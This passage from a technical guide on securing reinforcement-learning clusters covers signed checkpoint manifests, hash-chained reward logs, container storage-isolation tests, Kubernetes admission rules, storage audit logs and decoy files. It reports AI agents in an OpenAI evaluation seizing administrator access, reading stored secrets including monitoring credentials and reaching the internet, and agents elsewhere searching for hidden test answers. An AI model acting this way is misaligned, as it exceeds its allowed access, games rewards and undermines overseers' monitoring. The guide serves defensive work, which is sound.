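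Developers often turn the restriction off to load random-number state. PyTorch stores the state of its own generator in a tensor, but the state of the generator in NumPy, a numerical library, includes a type of array that PyTorch does not allow by default. Developers can allow that one type, but turning off the restriction for the whole file is easier. The table gives a safer format for each part of a checkpoint.

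| Contents | Common format | Format that can't name a function to run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Pickle | Safetensors |
| Optimizer state | Pickle | Safetensors |
| Learning-rate schedule, data position | Python objects in a pickle | JSON |
| Random-number state | Tensors and Python objects in a pickle | Safetensors, or numbers in JSON |
| Map of the pieces | Pickled `.metadata` file | JSON |

Some loaders also run Python code that comes with a model. In that case, a safe format for the weights isn't enough, and the code files need the same protection as the weights.

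### Signed manifests

A safetensors file with altered weights loads without an error as long as the tensors have the expected names and shapes. To detect the change, the loader needs a record of what the file should contain. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest.

A digest that the trainer saves beside the checkpoint reveals disk errors and incomplete copies but offers little protection against tampering, because anyone who can replace `step_400.pt` can usually also replace `step_400.sha256` with the digest of the new file. A digital signature solves this problem because only someone with the private key can produce one. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

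The trainer could sign each file separately, but then someone could combine validly signed weights from step 375 with the optimizer state from step 400. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends one signature over a manifest of all the files. For the *j*th checkpoint of a run, the procedure is:

1. The trainer computes the digest of each shard, or piece of the checkpoint, as it writes it: hᵢ = H(shardᵢ).
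2. It builds a manifest from these digests, the run, the step and the digest of the previous manifest: Mⱼ = (run, step, h₁, …, hₖ, H(Mⱼ₋₁)).
3. A signing service signs the manifest with a private key K: sⱼ = Sign(K, Mⱼ).
4. Before loading, the trainer or inference server checks the signature, then confirms that the run and step are the ones it expects.
5. It reads each shard, computes the digest again and compares it with the manifest. Only if every digest matches does it interpret the contents.

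The order of the last step matters most for pickle files, which can run code as soon as the loader starts to interpret them. A manifest for the hypothetical cluster might look like this, with shortened digests:

```json
{
  "run": "run42",
  "step": 400,
  "previous": "sha256:5d0c...",
  "files": {
    "weights-0.safetensors": "sha256:91ae...",
    "weights-1.safetensors": "sha256:c37b...",
    "optimizer-0.safetensors": "sha256:08f2...",
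    "optimizer-1.safetensors": "sha256:e6d4...",
    "state.json": "sha256:7a19..."
  }
}
```

Even code that escapes to a rollout node must not be able to reach the private key. The engineers could run the signing service on a separate machine that accepts requests only from the trainer. The public key should ship with the loaders' software, because a key stored in `ckpt` is as easy to replace as a digest stored there.

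Protecting the key isn't enough if someone can change a file before the service signs it. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but in other public accounts the intruders changed the company's software while it was being built, and the company then signed it with its own key. The same could happen on the cluster if the signing service read `step_400.pt` back from shared storage to compute its digest, so the trainer should compute the digests from the data in its own memory. The Coalition for Secure AI also advises producers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could change a model between the end of training and its publication.

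Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces the risk from a stolen key by issuing certificates that are valid only briefly. The signer first proves its identity, for example through the cloud account of an automated job. Sigstore also records each signing event in a public log where nobody can change earlier entries without being detected, so a team that monitors the log can spot signatures it did not make. For an unreleased model, the team could run a private copy of Sigstore.

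### The OpenSSF format and its tools

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for model signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with companies including Google and NVIDIA. An OMS signature is stored in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged. This file lists the name and digest of every model file, and one signature covers the whole list. The list can also include tokenizers, configuration files and datasets.

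The list follows in-toto, a standard format for claims about files. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, an envelope format called DSSE keeps the list and its signature in one file. An outer layer adds the certificate or key information a verifier needs. Organisations can sign with their own certificates, a plain key pair or Sigstore.

The reference tool is a Python package called model-signing. With a key pair, signing and checking a checkpoint directory takes two commands:

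```
model_signing sign key step_400 \
  --private_key trainer.key --signature step_400.sig

model_signing verify key step_400 \
  --public_key trainer.pub --signature step_400.sig
```

According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool can also sign with a hardware device, which can keep the private key out of the trainer's memory and files. The package description still lists it as alpha software, although its interface has been stable since version 1.0.

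Sigstore's release notes, *Releases*, describe a serious bug in version 1.0 that was fixed in version 1.0.1. When a signature check failed, the command-line tool could also report that the check had passed and exit with the code for success. A script that loaded the model after a successful exit would have accepted a changed file.

The notes also describe an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the tool accept files missing from the signed list. Teams should leave it off for checkpoints, because a loader that reads every file in a directory might load one that someone added.

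OMS has no standard fields yet for the run, step or previous manifest. Maruseac and colleagues list custom annotations as a future feature. Until then, engineers can write these values to a file in the checkpoint directory before signing, so the signature covers them.

NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. This shows the format works for large finished models. Reinforcement learning is more demanding, because the weights may change every few minutes and several machines may be waiting to load them.

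### Files that change between the check and the load

The `verify` command reads the checkpoint from disk, and the trainer then reads it again to load it. If someone replaces a shard between the two reads, the trainer loads unverified data. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attack. A slower check leaves more time to replace the shards that were checked first.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes this weakness in systems that check a model on the CPU and then move it to the GPU, and proposes checking it on the GPU instead. However, the paper's sample PyTorch code reads the model file to compute its digest, then passes the file's path to `torch.load`, which opens the file again. The file can still change in storage between the two reads, and this is the gap that matters most on a shared filesystem.

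For a shard that fits in memory, the remedy is to read it once and use the same bytes for both steps:

```python
import hashlib
from safetensors.torch import load

with open(path, "rb") as f:
    data = f.read()

if hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() != expected_digest:
    raise ValueError("shard does not match the manifest")

weights = load(data)
```

Later changes to the file have no effect because `data` is a private copy. Some loaders instead map the file into memory, which avoids the copy. Linux then reads each part of the file when the program uses it, and may discard that part and read it again later. The program could therefore compute the digest from one version of the file and load another.

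If the shards are too large for memory, the loader can copy them to a local disk that no other user can write to, then check and load the copies. Linux can protect these copies with its fs-verity feature. The kernel builds a Merkle tree by hashing each block of the file, then hashing groups of those digests together until only one remains. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, the file then becomes read-only, and the kernel checks all data programs read from it against the tree, so reading blocks that someone has changed on the disk fails.

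fs-verity doesn't stop someone from deleting the file and putting another in its place. The loader should open the file, ask the kernel for its fs-verity digest and compare that with the signed manifest. This digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the manifest must include both. The documentation lists support only for ext4, f2fs and btrfs. A client can't use fs-verity on files it reads over NFS or Lustre, and would have to copy them to a local disk first.

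*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks the weights even later, after they reach GPU memory. This detects any change made in storage or on the way to the GPU. It suits machines that send data from storage straight to the GPU, since a check on the CPU would need an extra copy. However, the loader must interpret the file before the check, so code in a harmful pickle file would already have run. The method is therefore much safer with safetensors files.

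### Old checkpoints with valid signatures

If someone replaces the whole `step_400` directory, including its manifest and signature, with the one from step 300, every digest still matches and the signature is still valid, because the trainer produced those files. The signed manifest records step 300, so the loader can reject the checkpoint by comparing that number with the step it was told to load. Without this check, it would load the older checkpoint and undo 100 steps of training.

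The loader must read the expected step from a place the attacker can't change, such as the signing service. The service can store the digest of the last manifest it signed for each run, and the loader can fetch that digest before a restart. If the checkpoints are in a versioned bucket, the service can also store the version IDs. The text file in which verl records the latest saved iteration is unsuitable because it is in the same directory as the checkpoints.

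Each manifest links to the previous one by its digest, so an investigator can tell if an earlier manifest is missing or has been altered. For example, the manifest for step 400 contains the digest that the manifest for step 375 should have. An investigator needs the service's separate record to detect that someone has deleted the newest checkpoints, because the remaining manifests still form a valid chain.

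Engineers sometimes need to return to an old checkpoint, for example after false rewards have affected several updates. The service should then require a separate approval and sign a record that the run resumes from step 300. Later manifests would link to this record, so an authorised return would look different from an attack. If the team deletes old checkpoints to save space, it can still keep their manifests, which are far smaller.

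While the trainer and inference server are both running, it is simpler for the trainer to send the manifest's digest over an authenticated connection when it announces new weights. The inference server can then identify exactly which files to accept without a signature. Signatures are most useful after a restart, when the program that wrote the checkpoint is no longer running.

### The cost of hashing

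Suppose one processor core can hash 1.5 gigabytes per second. For the 2-terabyte weights of a one-trillion-parameter model, the time on one core is

2,000 GB / 1.5 GB per second ≈ 1,333 seconds, or about 22 minutes.

More cores reduce the time only if the storage can deliver the data fast enough:

| Cores | Time to hash 2 TB | Required read speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 minutes | 1.5 GB per second |
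| 8 | 2 minutes 47 seconds | 12 GB per second |
| 64 | 21 seconds | 96 GB per second |

A 100-gigabit network connection carries at most 12.5 gigabytes per second, so about eight cores can hash the data as fast as it arrives. The speed in the last row would require eight such connections. Machines that each load a different part of the model can divide the hashing between them.

SHA-256 has to process a file in order, so it can't use 64 cores on one large file. The eight weight files in the verl tutorial would occupy only eight cores. The model-signing tool can avoid this by hashing parts of a file separately. Its default part size is 1 gigabyte, which gives about 2,000 parts for this model. Their 32-byte digests take up only 64 kilobytes in total.

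Whether hashing slows training depends on how often the system passes weights through files. prime-rl gives its inference server new weights after every step. If a step takes five minutes, hashing on one core would fall more than four steps behind during each check. With 64 cores, hashing would take 7 percent of the step, or less if the server hashes data as it arrives. LMSYS reports that loading a model of about one terabyte from disk takes several minutes, while hashing it on 64 cores would take about 10 seconds.

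Systems that send weights directly between GPUs need these checks only for saved checkpoints. A run that saves every 25 steps, at five minutes per step, would produce a checkpoint about every two hours, so one core could compute the digests in the background. Hashing a LoRA adapter, which may occupy less than a gigabyte, takes under a second.

Judging by published figures, 1.5 gigabytes per second seems reasonable for some hash functions but too high for others. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each with SHA-256, or 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds on a CPU to hash GPT2-XL, which occupied about 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. At that speed, about 0.33 gigabytes per second, one core would need about 100 minutes for 2 terabytes.

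Much of the difference in GPU speedup comes from the choice of hash function. Gan and Ghodsi point out that modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256 but not for the other functions they tested. Hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-256 was 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU, as on their CPU. With SHA3 on a workstation GPU, the speedup was 269-fold. Their best method needed 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for this model, while a simpler one that first copied the weights into a single block doubled the memory use.

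Hashing on a GPU was fast in these tests, but a 2-terabyte model is more than 200 times as large as the largest one tested. The GPUs hash the weights as a Merkle tree, which gives a different result from the file's ordinary digest, so the trainer must use the same method when it signs.

### Signed datasets and reward logs

A signature doesn't stop anyone who can read the weights from copying them. It also doesn't show that the training went well. If a rollout changes a reward before the trainer reads it, the trainer computes the wrong update and then signs the resulting weights. Later signature checks still succeed because the files are exactly what the trainer produced. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise notes that a signature doesn't show a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training process and data.

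The engineers can also protect the data that goes into each update by having the people who prepare a task sign a manifest of its prompt, input files and hidden tests. The rollout controller checks the inputs against this manifest before it starts an attempt, and the grader checks the tests before it runs them. If someone changes the expected date in the date task's test, the grader stops instead of scoring hundreds of groups against the wrong answer. Any correction to the task needs a new signed manifest.

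Gan and Ghodsi also check datasets, using a digest for each data source. They hash each example and add the results, so the digest doesn't depend on the order of the examples, which suits training that shuffles its data. With small batches, these checks took 41 percent of the data-processing time for an image dataset and 76 percent for a text dataset on a CPU. On a GPU, they took 13 and 5 percent.

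The sum is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset, so a trainer would learn from an altered example before the check failed. A separate digest for each task avoids this delay. Sums of digests also need to be long to resist forgery. Gan and Ghodsi use 64 bytes, while the standard version of this method uses 2,048.

The checkpoint's manifest can include the digest of the dataset's manifest, so a team can later tell which data produced the weights. In a post on the OMS project's site, a developer called ralphbean asked whether a model's signature should similarly include the digests of other signed records, such as those that list its training datasets. Sharif (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a chain of signed records for training data and weights. The draft is not an internet standard and was due to expire on October 2, 2026.

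A reward log grows continuously, so one manifest written in advance can't cover it. The grader can instead link its entries in a hash chain. If eⱼ is the *j*th entry, with the rollout, the reward and the digest of the trajectory, then

cⱼ = H(cⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined, and c₀ is a fixed starting value for the run. Changing one score changes that entry's chain value and all the later ones.

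Anyone who can write to the log could recompute the rest of the chain, because the calculation needs no secret. The grader therefore has to sign the latest value, or send it directly to the trainer, at the end of each step. The trainer recalculates the chain and compares the result with that value before it computes any advantages. This check takes well under a second for 4,096 short entries per step. If many graders run at once, each can keep its own chain.

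The checkpoint's manifest can also include the latest chain value. If a team later finds that someone changed the log, it can compare the log with the value in each checkpoint's manifest. If the log matches the value at step 400 but not the one at step 425, the change affects an entry written after step 400. If the trainer had skipped its own check, the team could then resume from step 400.

The chain protects only what the grader and controller write. If a rollout tricks the grader into giving a false reward, the grader adds that reward to the chain like any other. The same is true of false command output like that in the OpenAI transcripts.

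## Testing and monitoring storage isolation

Signatures and hash chains reveal changes to files that a rollout should not be able to reach. Its actual access depends on the image, the user ID, the node, the file server and the cloud role, and no single configuration file shows the combined result. The engineers of the hypothetical cluster therefore need to test access from inside a rollout container.

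### A test that runs like a rollout

The rollout controller should start the test the same way it starts a real attempt, with the same image, user ID, service account and type of node, because a container that an engineer starts by hand may have different mounts.

Before the test, the engineers put a small file called `marker` in `ckpt`, `rewards`, `tests`, the task's folder and the rollout's `scratch` folder. Each marker contains a random string and has the same owner and mode as the files beside it, except that the task folder's marker has permissions that let everyone write to it, so only the read-only mount can stop a write.

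The test first compares the container's mounts, which Linux lists in `/proc/self/mountinfo`, with an approved list. It then tries the markers and two network addresses:

```python
import errno, socket

def open_file(path, mode):
    try:
        open(path, mode).close()
        return "success"
    except OSError as e:
        return errno.errorcode[e.errno]

def connect(address, port):
    try:
        socket.create_connection((address, port), timeout=3).close()
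        return "success"
    except OSError:
        return "no connection"

checks = [
    (open_file("/task/marker", "rb"), "success"),
    (open_file("/task/marker", "r+b"), "EROFS"),
    (open_file("/work/marker", "r+b"), "success"),
    (open_file("/shared/run42/ckpt/marker", "rb"), "ENOENT"),
    (open_file("/shared/run42/rewards/marker", "r+b"), "ENOENT"),
    (open_file("/shared/run42/tests/marker", "rb"), "ENOENT"),
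    (connect("10.20.1.5", 2049), "no connection"),
    (connect("169.254.169.254", 80), "no connection"),
]
if any(actual != expected for actual, expected in checks):
    raise SystemExit("storage isolation test failed")
```

`ENOENT` means the path doesn't exist, and `EROFS` means the filesystem is read-only. The script opens files for writing with mode `r+b` but writes nothing to them. On a bucket mount, the storage service may not refuse a write until the program closes the file, so the test there has to upload a marked file.

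The last two checks try to connect to the file server and the cloud's metadata service. They use IP addresses because a failed name lookup would look like a blocked connection. A team that relies on AWS's hop limit should also request a session token, since the connection may succeed even when the reply with the token can't reach the container.

Any difference from the expected result stops the launch, including an unexpected failure. For example, if the test can't read `/task/marker`, the set-up is faulty, and the same fault may have caused the other reads to fail. The engineers should also connect to the file server from a training node at the same time, because a server that is down looks the same as one behind a firewall.

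### Results for `/shared/run42`

The table shows invented results for two pods from earlier in the example. The original pod runs as root and mounts the whole run, while the corrected pod runs as user 20001 and mounts two folders. The file server uses root squash, and file permissions let every user read the hidden tests.

| Check | Expected | Original pod | Corrected pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| List storage mounts | `/task`, `/work` | `/shared/run42` | `/task`, `/work` |
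| Read the task marker | Success | No such file | Success |
| Open the task marker for writing | Read-only filesystem | No such file | Read-only filesystem |
| Open the `/work` marker for writing | Success | No such file | Success |
| Read the `ckpt` marker | No such file | Permission denied | No such file |
| Read it as user 2001 | Cannot switch user | Success | Cannot switch user |
| Open the `rewards` marker for writing | No such file | Success | No such file |
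| Read the `tests` marker | No such file | Success | No such file |
| Connect to the file server | No connection | Success | Success |
| Connect to the metadata service | No connection | No connection | No connection |

If the test gets "Permission denied" when it tries to read the checkpoint marker, that counts as a failure. The error shows that the container has mounted the directory and that only the user ID protects it. The read succeeds when the test switches to the trainer's ID, 2001. For containers that run as root, the test should therefore repeat every file check with the trainer's and grader's IDs.

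The corrected pod has the right mounts, but it fails one check because model-written code could still send its own requests to the file server. That failure is enough to stop the launch, so the engineers add a firewall rule and run the test again.

A container can't list its node's mounts, so the engineers inspect those in a separate check on the node. A rollout node should have no general `/shared` mount and no trainer volumes.

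Each blocked connection takes three seconds to time out, so running both connection checks in all 4,096 containers of a training step would add about 6.8 hours of container time. It takes less container time to run the test once for each combination of image, identity and node type before a launch, and afterwards in a small sample of containers.

Passing the test doesn't rule out other routes. After OpenAI rebuilt its package repository on July 6, 2026, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, according to the timeline in OpenAI's report. About 35 hours after those failures, agents reached the internet. A test that repeated the failed requests would have passed until then.

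### Rules that reject a pod before it starts

Admission rules can catch some of these mistakes before Kubernetes creates the pod. In *5.2.12 Minimize the admission of HostPath volumes*, the security company Tenable notes that without such rules, Kubernetes doesn't restrict `hostPath` volumes, and recommends at least one policy against them.

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels of restriction, which administrators can apply to a namespace with a built-in admission controller. The Privileged level restricts nothing. Baseline forbids `hostPath` volumes and privileged containers. Restricted also limits pods to eight volume types and requires them to run without root.

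Restricted doesn't allow `nfs` volumes, so it would reject both pods in the table. But it does allow `persistentVolumeClaim` and `csi`, and a pod could use either to mount the same training storage. Many rollouts also need root, which Restricted forbids. For these, the engineers can combine Baseline with their own rule about volumes.

Once the storage broker delivers inputs and collects results, a rollout pod needs only its temporary `emptyDir` disk. The rule can then be very short:

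```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: rollout-volumes
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: [""]
        apiVersions: ["v1"]
        operations: ["CREATE"]
        resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
    - expression: >-
        !has(object.spec.volumes) ||
        object.spec.volumes.all(v, has(v.emptyDir))
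      message: Rollout pods may use only emptyDir volumes.
```

The expression adapts an example in the Kubernetes 1.34 documentation that rejects only `gitRepo` volumes. A list of allowed types is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also rejects types the engineers didn't think of. Kubernetes and EKS add their access tokens as `projected` volumes before the check, so the rule also rejects a pod that would have received a token by mistake. The policy has no effect until the engineers bind it to the rollout namespace with the action `Deny`. They can then submit a pod with a `hostPath` volume and confirm that Kubernetes rejects it.

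A team that still mounts PersistentVolumes needs rules for those as well, because a rule that only checks pods for `hostPath` accepts a claim whose PersistentVolume is a directory on the node. Kyverno's *Limit hostPath PersistentVolumes to Specific Directories* is a separate rule that restricts such volumes to `/data`. Kubernetes warns that limiting pods to certain host directories works only if the mounts are also read-only, because an untrusted pod with write access may be able to get around the limits.

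Some teams send an alert when someone creates such a pod instead of rejecting it. Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod created with a Sensitive hostPath Volume* describes one such alert and its false alarms. For example, Elastic's own monitoring agent triggers it by mounting `/proc`, `/etc/kubernetes` and `/var/log`. Rejection is better for rollouts because an alert comes after the pod has started. Neither helps against code that has root on a node and starts containers there, bypassing Kubernetes.

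### What storage logs record

Storage logs can show access that the tests and admission rules missed. Lustre's metadata servers can keep a changelog, a central record of operations on files and directories. Early changelogs were weak evidence. The release notes for Lustre 2.0 (2010) describe a rough audit trail without user information. *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (Buisson, 2017) presents patches that add the user and group IDs, the client's network identifier, and entries for opening and closing files.

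Lustre can also record failed attempts to open a file, which helps identify who tried to gain access. Buisson's patch *record denied OPEN in Changelogs* (2019) leaves these entries off by default.

Degremont (2021) points out in *Lustre log question(s)* that a changelog doesn't record what a program wrote to a file. An entry could show that a rollout node opened `step_400.pt` for writing, but the engineers would need the checkpoint's digest to tell whether its contents changed. The entry also identifies the node rather than the container, so they would need the scheduler's records to see which rollouts were running there.

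Buisson recommends allowing 125 bytes per changelog entry. In his test, reading 10,000 files added 20,000 entries. At that rate, if each of 4,096 rollouts opened 1,000 files, a training step would add about 8.2 million entries, or one gigabyte. With 32 busy clients, writing the changelog became the bottleneck, and he suggested keeping it on a separate device or in memory. Those measurements are from 2017, so a site should repeat them on the version it runs. Entries stay on disk until someone clears them, so they can fill the disk if the log reader fails.

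The Linux NFS server doesn't keep a log of every file operation. Linux's general audit system doesn't provide one either, because it mainly monitors system calls and the NFS server works inside the kernel. Some commercial filesystems keep their own audit logs. In HPE's *Example Log Entries for Audited File System Operations*, an entry gives the time, operation, user ID, client address and result. Under AUTH_SYS, a process with root access could make its requests appear in such a log under the trainer's user ID.

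Audit logs can also leave out repeated operations to save space. According to HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations*, the system logs repeated reads of one file by the same user and client only once within a set interval. It also holds entries in memory for up to ten seconds, so a crash could lose them.

Bucket logs can record the role, object key and operation for each request. AWS and Google Cloud normally leave logging of object reads and writes off, so an administrator has to enable it. Reads from a local cache don't reach the bucket, so they don't appear in its logs. If the storage driver uses one role for every pod, the logs can't show which pod made a request.

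| Method | What it records | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre changelog | Changes to files and directories, and optionally opens and denied opens | File contents, and which container used the node | About 125 bytes per entry, and slower metadata operations |
| NFS server's audit log, where available | Time, operation, reported user ID, client address, result | Some repeated reads, and the real user if root chose another ID | Storage and processing for each entry |
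| Bucket data-access log | Role, object key, operation, time | Reads from a cache, and which pod used a shared role | A stored entry for each request, often with a fee |
| Decoy file with an alert | Access to a file that nobody needs | Access to other files, and the reason for it | Staff time to investigate alerts |

Separate storage makes these logs cheaper and more useful. In the original design, rollout nodes read and write the shared tree all day, so an alert on their access would be useless. Once the checkpoints, reward log and hidden tests are on storage that rollouts never use, the engineers can log only those stores and investigate every request from a rollout node or role.

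### Decoy files and the DeepSeek search

A decoy is a file that no component or person needs, such as a false reference answer in `tests`. The storage log sends an alert when something opens the decoy. Decoys work best where no rollout should have access, because a rollout can open one there only if the isolation has failed.

An alert that a decoy file was opened doesn't prove that the model was looking for answers. The DeepSeek agent that crashed a kernel by searching every file from the root directory would also have opened any decoy it could read. Huang and colleagues list that search among failures caused by ordinary commands and mistakes, not deliberate attempts at damage. Other agents on the platform did search deliberately for leftover answers, and both kinds of search can trigger the same alert.

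Suppose the engineers had put a decoy in the original `/shared/run42/tests`. If one rollout in 100 searched all files for an ordinary reason and one in 1,000 went looking for answers, a step of 4,096 rollouts would produce about 41 alerts from ordinary searches and four from agents looking for answers, or about 9 percent of the total. At these invented rates, an automatic penalty for opening a decoy would mostly punish ordinary searches.

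People and maintenance programs also trigger alerts. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions* counts both listing a directory with `ls` and running a storage policy scan as open events. Alerts should therefore cover the decoy file instead of its directory, and exclude known backup and scanning accounts.

The engineers have to read the trajectory to judge intent. A command that opens only the reference answers is stronger evidence of intent than one that searches the whole system. The decoy can also contain a unique false value. If that value appears in the submitted solution, the model used what it read.

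### OpenAI's alert of June 27

Someone also has to act on an alert. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find reachable services. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package repository as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

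Agents had gained administrator access to the repository the day before. Responders found the administrator account and took the repository offline only after the early July outage and another alert on July 5. An internal team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access around May 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

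Stopping the evaluation in June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents found a new way to the internet after OpenAI had rebuilt the repository. But a fuller investigation could have found the administrator access about eight days earlier. On the hypothetical cluster, the engineers should decide in advance that if any rollout accesses the checkpoints, reward log or hidden tests, they will stop the affected rollouts until someone explains the access.

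OpenAI's August report lists its monitoring improvements under the heading "Changes made", but the text describes several as unfinished. OpenAI is adding decoy-like tripwires and automated probers, which are programs that regularly test whether controls work. It is also developing a tool to stop evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task. The report gives no results for any of these.

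OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If on-call teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, this would have reversed the default that staff followed.

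OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI made that estimate afterward, when it knew what to look for. The report doesn't give the monitor's false-alarm rate or show that the monitor has stopped a new incident.

The monitoring system also needs protection. Axios reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A team should send its logs to a system that the nodes can't administer, and raise an alert when a sensor stops reporting.

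### When to repeat the tests

OpenAI warns that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap. On the hypothetical cluster, one engineer might widen the rollout role's permissions to fix a failed upload, and another might open network access to the storage service's address so that containers can install a package. To download a checkpoint, a rollout needs credentials, a network route and a role with enough permissions, so each change could be harmless alone but the two together could make the download possible.

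A new container image can switch the default user from 20001 to root. A new storage driver may use the node's role instead of the pod's. A scheduler change can put rollouts on a node that also holds a trainer's volumes. According to the Kubernetes documentation, identical pods with `hostPath` volumes may behave differently on different nodes because the nodes hold different files. Passing a test on one node is therefore weak evidence that storage is isolated on a new group of nodes.

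The rollout controller can enforce retesting. After each successful test, it records the image digest, driver version, role policy and node configuration, and it blocks rollouts if any of these has since changed. Engineers should also run the test daily, because someone can change the file server's exports or a firewall rule without changing anything the controller records.
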